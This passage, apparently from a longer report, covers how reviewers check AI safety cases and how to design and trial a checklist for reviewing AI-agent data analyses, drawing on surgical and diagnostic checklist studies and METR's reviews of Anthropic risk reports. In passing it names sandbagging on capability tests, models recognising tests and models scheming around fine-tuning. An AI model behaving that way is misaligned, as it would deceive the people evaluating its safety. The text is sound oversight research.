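The method has three stages. In the first, the developer makes a positive case and writes down the assumptions behind each step as explicit side-claims, such as "The model in use will have the same tools as the model in the test." A reviewer who knows about the planned upgrade can then see that this claim is false.

At this stage the developer also has to judge how much the evidence adds. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence, because high confidence may have little to do with it. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure beforehand that the model can't break into networks, and that a model without the ability would always fail the test. If a capable model would fail every attempt only 5% of the time, the reviewer's confidence should rise to

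0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 99%.

But if weak prompting or deliberate underperformance means that a capable model would fail every attempt half the time, it should rise only to

0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 89%.

Only nine points of the 89% come from the test. The other 80 come from the reviewer's starting assumption, so the figure is less reassuring than it may look. In the Nimrod case, the conclusion rested mostly on a similar assumption.

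In the second stage, the developer and others look for defeaters and try to answer them. Until somebody refutes a defeater, the part of the argument it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that part, including the claim that the system is safe. A reviewer who can't decide whether a defeater is justified can therefore keep treating that part as unsupported. In the third stage, the developer records any minor doubts that remain, and somebody must explicitly accept the risk.

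Defeaters are useful whether bad reviews come from bias or from lack of knowledge. If reviewers are biased towards judging a system safe, the method requires them to look for reasons against that judgement, as guided reflection requires doctors to write down the findings against their diagnosis. If reviewers lack knowledge, a defeater that somebody else has found can supply it, and a collection of past defeaters can serve as a content checklist. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) begins to organise such a collection. But telling reviewers to search for defeaters without giving them examples has the same weakness as a bias prompt, because they still have to think of the right one themselves.

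Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the search for flaws among people with different aims. The developer's team argues for safety as strongly as it can and looks for weaknesses in its own argument. Then people elsewhere in the company try to find flaws, followed by reviewers from outside the company. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out.

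The comparison is only partly convincing. Opposing biases cancel only if both sides are about equally skilled and have access to the same evidence. An outside reviewer who doesn't know that models can recognise tests won't notice when a safety case overlooks this, however hostile they are. In support of the approach, Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch inadvertently. Someone involved in the review attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming the system was safe. That may be right, but it's one case, and the reviewers may also have known things the developers didn't.

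A missed defeater can matter a great deal, because most safety cases need many claims to be true together. Barrett and colleagues calculated that to be 95% confident in a seven-component fragment of a safety case, one would have to be 99.3% confident in each component, if the components are independent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If a reviewer then finds a flaw that lowers confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the whole fragment falls to about 77% (0.993⁶ × 0.8).

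These figures are better for comparing weaknesses than for deciding whether to release a model. The inputs are hard to estimate, and Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and only one positively. To make their estimates reproducible, Barrett's team asked 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts in various fields and judge how likely each defeater was to hold up. The panel's estimate was 66% for the defeater that evaluators bias the choice of tasks under pressure, and 19% for the defeater that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

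### Outside reviews of AI developers

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training. The most substantial outside reviews come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has assessed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Unlike the cyberattack template, these reports mostly argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it may be able to do.

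METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also claimed that this would hold for future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope is a good way to deal with upgrades because a reviewer can check whether a new model falls inside it.

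Anthropic's report covered nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, according to METR's *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*. This gives a reviewer nine specific things to check, but it could also discourage them from thinking of a tenth, much as the Berlin students seemed less willing to choose a diagnosis when their list left it out. Anthropic released both an internal review and METR's, which provided two of the layers of criticism that Barrett and colleagues recommend.

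For a later model, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarised Anthropic's case and what the public version would leave out, then assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. METR worked from an unredacted version that Anthropic provided. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but that further analysis would improve it in places. METR reviewed two successive versions of the report and recorded how its reviews differed.

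METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives the clearest examples of what an outside reviewer can catch. It reviews another Anthropic report, on the risk that a model might automate AI research. One objection concerns survey evidence. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys, meaning estimates that match what turns out to be true. METR could raise this undermining defeater because it had studied the problem.

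METR's other objection was that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, and that the argument overlooked the risk this could add. This is an undercutting defeater because it identifies a gap in the argument. A general prompt to ask how the conclusion could be wrong might have led someone to this objection, but METR's familiarity with AI research presumably helped.

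METR published two versions of this review as well. One covered the section as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. A process in which the developer can revise the argument after criticism is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind.

These reviews show that outsiders can find real weaknesses, but the share they find is unknown because nobody planted errors in Anthropic's reports or has a complete list of their flaws. An outside reviewer who starts from the developer's report may also accept too much of its framing, as Leveson feared. A second, independent review of the same report would give some idea of how much one reviewer misses, as it did for Greenwell and colleagues.

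### Two questions about the invented case

Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of 19 questions for developers who write inability cases about cyberattacks. Six concern cognitive biases and the rest cover logic, the future and completeness. The question on confirmation bias is whether the developer has looked for evidence against the safety claim and for other interpretations of evidence that seems to support it. A reviewer could ask the same about the invented case. The reviewer could also ask about the case's content, such as whether the testers gave the model the prompts, tools, time and extra training that a determined attacker would use.

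| Planted flaw | Bias question | Content question |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort to draw out the ability | Likely to expose it, if the reviewer knows how much prompts and tools matter | Exposes it directly |
| Test harder and narrower than the real task | May expose it, if the reviewer knows how criminals work | Unlikely to expose it |
| Model may have recognised the test | Exposes it only if the reviewer knows that this can happen | Unlikely to expose it |
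| Later upgrade | Unlikely to expose it | May expose it, if the reviewer asks which tools will come later |

These are judgments about how the questions would work, not test results. The bias question does better here than the medical trials might suggest, because it gives the reviewer the specific task of looking for other interpretations. The reviewer has to explain the model's 200 failures without assuming that it lacks the ability, and possible explanations include poor prompting, an unusually hard test and deliberate underperformance. The question doesn't lead the reviewer to consider the upgrade, which hasn't happened yet and so can't explain the failures. "Was my judgment affected by any bias?" wouldn't lead the reviewer to the upgrade or to any of the three explanations.

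The examples that Barrett and colleagues attach to their bias questions make the questions even more useful. The example for confirmation bias is a developer who notices that the chosen test is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. The example for overconfidence is a developer who learns that similar methods have failed to draw out an ability. These examples describe the second and first planted flaws, respectively, almost exactly. A reviewer who found the flaws this way would therefore owe much of the success to the examples' content, although both items appear under "Cognitive Biases".

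The content question reliably exposes one flaw but helps little in finding the others. Reviewers would catch the rest with three more questions, about the difficulty of the test, signs that the model recognised it, and plans for upgrades. But someone who has planted the flaws can easily write the right questions. In a real case, the reviewer wouldn't know whether the list covered the flaw that mattered.

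The content question could also produce false alarms. Testers can always try one more prompt, so a reviewer could object to every inability case, including the sound ones. Chauvin's junior reviewers had this problem when they judged whether papers said enough about harms. The question would work better if it also specified how much effort is enough, such as a fixed number of expert hours or a comparison with outside testers' best results.

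## Designing and testing a checklist for reviewers of AI outputs

A reviewer can miss a problem that the checklist covers by ticking the box without looking. Anyone designing a checklist for reviewers of AI outputs therefore has to choose good items and get reviewers to check each one. Surgeons have argued for more than a decade about which matters more.

### One surgical checklist, two results

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Most cover simple facts, such as the patient's identity, any allergies and whether the sponge count is complete.

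*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, began using the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison in 101 hospitals, after the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

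| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. With 28 times as many operations, the Ontario study could easily have detected a halving of deaths. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher.

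The wording of the lists probably doesn't explain the difference. Most Ontario hospitals used a Canadian version and four used WHO's own, and the effect didn't vary much between versions.

One explanation is that Ontario adopted the list badly. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from management, and a visit from the researchers, who first told the hospital where its care fell short. Three of them began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. Ontario required no formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran an educational programme. Its hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after the first few months. Leape, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

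*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' records with video of 45 operations in a Danish operating room. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items on average, but on the video they said only 47% aloud at the right time. Staff may have checked a few others silently, but a tick in the record is poor evidence that anyone did the check.

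The other explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work better when they know that somebody is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but the staff in the other rooms presumably knew about the project too. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and his co-authors add that the claimed benefit was larger than the combined effect of the list's parts. They also note that hospitals already required many of those parts, which matters because a list adds little where people already do what it says.

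Results from individual hospitals in the first study support both sides. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The list could plausibly have caused both changes. At another, staff took all six tracked safety measures for 94% of patients both before and after the list was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have helped, or the cause may have been unrelated to the list.

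Urbach and another surgeon, Dimick, debated Haynes and his colleague Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande pointed to South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a coaching and team-training programme. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths across the state didn't fall, and that hospitals that complete such a programme differ from those that don't. The only randomised trial at the time, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths. The trial also left out patients in the checklist group whose teams hadn't complied.

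The dispute remains open, but an AI company testing a checklist can learn from it. If careful reviewers complete the checklist and hurried ones skip it, reviews with a completed checklist will contain fewer errors even if the checklist is useless. Surgical teams likewise tend to skip their checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

The AHRQ brief raises similar concerns about checklists for diagnosis. In experiments, participants have to use the checklist on every case, whereas doctors in a clinic may use it only some of the time. Most studies also left out possible harms, such as lost time and extra laboratory tests and scans. The equivalent harms in AI review are slower approvals and needless reruns of sound analyses. The brief concludes that diagnostic checklists are not ready for use in clinical practice.

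### Decisions to make before writing the items

A reviewer could use the checklist before seeing the AI's answer, during the review or after a first verdict. In several medical experiments, including Sibbald's in 2019, people used a checklist after their first verdict and rarely changed their minds. Working through every feature first may do harm, as it did in the older experiment by Norman's group. These results suggest that the best time is probably after a quick first read but before any verdict, though none of the trials compared all three times.

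The checklist also needs a definite trigger. In Copenhagen, staff left out the final part of the surgical checklist in 9 of 45 operations. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* suggests that teams neglect this part because no specific event prompts it. Review software can provide a trigger by opening the checklist before it offers an "approve" button.

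Reviewers should be able to go back to the data, code and logs while they use the checklist because, in one experiment, a checklist for heart examinations helped only doctors who could examine the simulated patient again. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* gives a likely reason. Residents with a checklist spent 32 seconds rechecking a heart tracing and looked at 65% of its twelve parts, compared with 21 seconds and 55% for those with a general prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the extra time alone could explain the benefit.

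Checklist items should be specific. According to AHRQ, the most successful medical checklists name exact tasks, such as washing one's hands with soap, and prevent *slips*, in which a person knows what to do but forgets a step. A general item such as "What else can it be?" gives no hint of what the reviewer might have missed. Not knowing what to check is a different problem from a slip, but a specific item such as "check that prices are adjusted for splits" can sometimes supply the missing knowledge, so the reviewer only has to remember the step. The Berlin experiment supports this, because a list helped students when it contained the answer. But Nickerson's trial suggests that a list of named problems can lead people to see problems that aren't there, so an item should also describe a normal result, although this suggestion is an inference.

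There is less evidence on length. Braz's code reviewers did about as well with 22 items as with seven. In Copenhagen, staff said 40% of the items aloud in the 15-item first part, 47% in the eight-item second part and 57% in the five-item last part when they did that part at all, but the parts differed in many ways besides length. In *Medical Physics Practice Guideline 4.a*, Fong de los Santos, Evans and colleagues (2015) warn of "checklist fatigue" and advise including only steps that are critical and often missed. A limit of eight items is a judgment about how many people will tolerate for every output, and no trial supports that exact number.

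Novices and experts may need different versions. In Sibbald's 2014 experiment, checklists removed more errors for novices, but largely because novices made more errors. It therefore seems sensible to give novices a definition and an example with each item. Experts could read the output in their own way first and then use the bare list, since Berbaum's checklist hindered experienced radiologists. These suggestions are inferences, because none of the trials compared such versions.

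Reporting a flaw should take no more work than approving the output. *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment, strongly supports this: people flagged fewer errors when they had to type in a correction. A checklist that asks for written evidence could have the same effect if reviewers have to write only when they object. It is better to ask for the same short entry whether or not the reviewer finds a problem, and never to require the corrected answer.

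Finally, the list has to warn reviewers that it is incomplete, and a sentence saying so is probably not enough. Kämmer and colleagues told their students that the right diagnosis might be missing, and the list still made them more confident when it was missing. An item that makes reviewers search for an unlisted flaw should be harder to ignore, for the same reason that safety engineers make people search for defeaters, though this too is an inference.

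### An eight-item list for a data analysis

The checklist below follows these decisions. It is for reviewing a data analysis by an AI agent, such as the report on share prices, and nobody has tested it.

| | Action | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the raw data and count the rows | Source, number of rows, first and last dates, and any difference from the report |
| 2 | Look up how the data provider defines each main variable | The definition, including adjustments (for share prices, splits and dividends) |
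| 3 | Plot each main variable and find its largest jump | Date and size of the jump, and a document that explains it |
| 4 | Find every row that the code drops, fills in or changes | Number of rows, and the line of code |
| 5 | Count the analyses in the agent's log | Number run, number reported, and the result least favourable to the conclusion |
| 6 | Recalculate the main figure without the most extreme observation | Both figures |
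| 7 | Write down another explanation for the result | What the data would look like if it were true, and what they do look like |
| 8 | Spend five minutes looking for a flaw that items 1 to 7 would not reveal | The flaw, or the places searched |

For each item, the reviewer chooses "no problem", "flaw" or "can't tell". If the agent's log is missing, for example, the reviewer chooses "can't tell" for item 5. Nobody can approve the analysis until every "can't tell" is resolved.

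In the share analysis, the reviewer finds no problem with item 1. The file has 500 rows, one for each trading day, as the report says. Checking item 2 shows that the provider's closing prices are not adjusted for splits. A reviewer who has never heard of splits can now look up the term.

Item 3 requires the reviewer who never plotted the prices to plot them, which shows the 90% fall. The reviewer who took the fall for a panic has to find a document that supports that explanation. News outlets would have reported a panic of this size, so finding no reports should make the reviewer doubt it, and the company's announcements would mention the split.

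For item 4, the reviewer finds no changed rows. For item 5, the reviewer finds that the agent ran one analysis and reported it. If the agent had run 40 analyses and reported only the most striking, the reviewer would have good reason to worry, since about two of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

Item 6 is useful even to a reviewer who skipped the earlier items, because the reported rise in volatility disappears when the day of the split is removed. A real crash could produce the same pattern, so the instructions should say that a large change in the result under item 6 is a reason to return to item 3 and doesn't count as a flaw by itself. Otherwise reviewers will reject sound analyses of companies whose share price really did crash.

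Item 7 borrows from guided reflection. For example, if the new chief executive had made the shares riskier, the plot should show larger movements on many days, but it shows ordinary days and a single sharp drop. Item 8 must allow "none found" as an answer, or reviewers will invent flaws to finish the checklist.

### Revising the list from its misses

Testing starts with a small pilot. Fong de los Santos and colleagues list four reasons why people don't follow a checklist: they don't know about it, disagree with it, don't understand what it requires, or lack the time or skill to follow it. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and a lack of time or skill may require changing the work around the checklist.

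After that, the most useful information comes from flaws that somebody discovers after a reviewer has approved the analysis. The team logs each one and compares it with what the reviewer wrote. Suppose that the log contains 20 such misses after three months:

| What the log shows | Misses | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| No item covered the flaw | 7 | Add an item or widen one |
| The reviewer skipped the item or ticked it without evidence | 5 | Shorten the list, or have software do the step |
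| The reviewer did the check but didn't recognise the flaw | 6 | Add an example or a threshold |
| The reviewer lacked the data or the log | 2 | Make the agent supply it |

Five of the seven flaws that the checklist didn't cover are of the same kind. The agent had studied only companies that still exist, and leaving out the bankrupt ones makes past returns look too good. The team widens item 1 so that reviewers also have to name one company in the data that has since failed. The list still has eight items, and a reviewer can't complete the new step without looking at the data.

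In four of the six cases where the reviewer didn't recognise the flaw, they had recorded a large change in item 6 but approved the analysis anyway. The team therefore adds a threshold. If the main figure changes by more than a quarter, the answer is "can't tell" until item 3 explains the observation.

The log can also provide a better warning that the list is incomplete. Suppose reviewers and others found 50 flaws during the three months, and the list covered 36 of them (72%). The top of the next version could then read "14 of the last 50 flaws were not on this list". The true coverage is probably below 72%, because people are more likely to find the flaws that a list tells them to look for.

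A second review of a random sample of outputs gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are the same, the second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws. If the second also found half of all the flaws, there were 20 in total. Together the two found 16, so about four remain. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both used the same checklist and missed the same unlisted flaws, the estimate would be too low, so the second reviewer should work without the checklist.

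### A trial with five groups

Even a careful log can't show whether reviewers would have done just as well without the list. For that, researchers have to assign reviewers to groups at random:

| Group | What reviewers receive |
|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary request to review the analyses |
| Attention prompt | The same request, plus a sentence saying that some analyses contain serious errors and that reviewers should look for them |
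| Debiasing list | The prompt and questions about the reviewer's own thinking |
| Content list | The prompt and subject-specific items |
| Both lists | The prompt and both lists |

One group gets only the attention prompt because a single instruction made a large difference to the code reviewers in Braz's study. Without this group, researchers could credit a checklist with an improvement that one sentence would have produced.

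For the trial, item 7 of the eight-item list should move to the debiasing list because it concerns the reviewer's own reasoning, and item 8 should appear on both lists. A reviewer of a finished analysis should be able to act on every question about bias, which wasn't true of the debiasing checklist in Shimizu's experiment.

Each person reviews the same 40 analyses, of which 20 contain one seeded error each and 20 are clean. The people who plant the errors should not see the content list, and the people who write the list should not see the errors. Otherwise, the list could cover every seeded error, which would be unrealistic. The researchers can report results separately for errors that the list names and errors that it leaves out. Independent experts should confirm that the seeded errors are real and that the clean analyses contain no errors.

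The trial measures misses, false alarms, time and confidence. A reviewer who rejects a flawed analysis for a reason other than the seeded error has still missed that error, and an objection to a clean analysis counts as a false alarm only if the experts judge it mistaken. Scorers should not know which group a reviewer was in. Software records the time spent on each review. Reviewers state their confidence in each verdict so that the researchers can see whether a checklist makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

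The software should also record which files people open, since the Danish video shows how unreliable their ticks may be. But the main comparison should count everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the list. Dropping the people who ignored it would bring back the problem with the surgical studies.

### How many reviewers

Suppose that reviewers with only the attention prompt find 50% of the seeded errors, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with the content list. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each group is

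(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the list has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference, so detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many judgments. A slightly different version of the formula gives 388, and 390 is a convenient round number.

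This would be enough if every judgment came from a different person. But each reviewer judges 20 flawed analyses, and one person's judgments are not independent. The *design effect* measures how much information this loses. If the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is 0.1, the design effect is

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

Each group therefore needs 390 × 2.9 = 1,131 judgments. At 20 per reviewer, that is 57 people per group, or 285 across the five groups. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess that a pilot should check. If it is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8 and each group needs 94 people.

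At half an hour per analysis, 285 people reviewing 40 analyses each would spend 5,700 hours. Giving each person only ten flawed and ten clean analyses would reduce the design effect to 1.9 and the total to 3,750 hours, although each group would need 75 people. However, the result would depend on fewer examples of each kind of flaw, unless different reviewers received different sets.

These numbers are for one comparison, but five groups can be paired in ten ways. If the researchers choose four comparisons in advance and divide the 5% false-positive risk equally among them, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.50 and each group needs about 80 people (with 20 flawed analyses each). Testing all ten this way would require about 95 people per group.

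Comparing the debiasing list with the content list, which is the central comparison in the medical debate, may require even more participants. If the debiasing list raised detection to 53% and the content list raised it to 60%, a trial with 57 people per group would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Reaching 80% power would take about 114 people per group, and more if the analysis corrected for several comparisons.

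The "both lists" group makes the content list's effect easier to detect. Researchers can combine this group with the content group and compare them with the attention and debiasing groups combined. Each side then has 114 people, enough to detect an effect of about seven points. But this works only if the content list has a similar effect with and without the debiasing list. If reviewers with two lists hurry through both, the average will hide any resulting difference in the content list's effect.

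False alarms need a separate power calculation. With 57 people per group, 20 clean analyses each and the same correlation, the trial could reliably detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 17%, but not a much smaller one. If 10 in 100 analyses are flawed in ordinary work, that rise would add about six false alarms per 100 analyses, while reviewers would catch one extra flaw. A trial large enough to show the benefit could therefore miss a harm that outweighs it. The researchers should decide before they see the results how many false alarms they would accept for each extra flaw caught.

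Half of the analyses in this trial are flawed, probably far more than most reviewers would meet at work. AHRQ wants future tests to include experienced people, realistic conditions and a realistic mix of cases. A second trial could therefore add an occasional seeded error to the ordinary work of whole teams, with somebody ready to remove it before anyone acts on the result. It would be better to assign the checklist to teams than to individuals, because reviewers in one office would soon share a useful list. Urbach and colleagues recommend a design that would suit this second trial, in which every team starts without the list and begins using it on a randomly chosen date.
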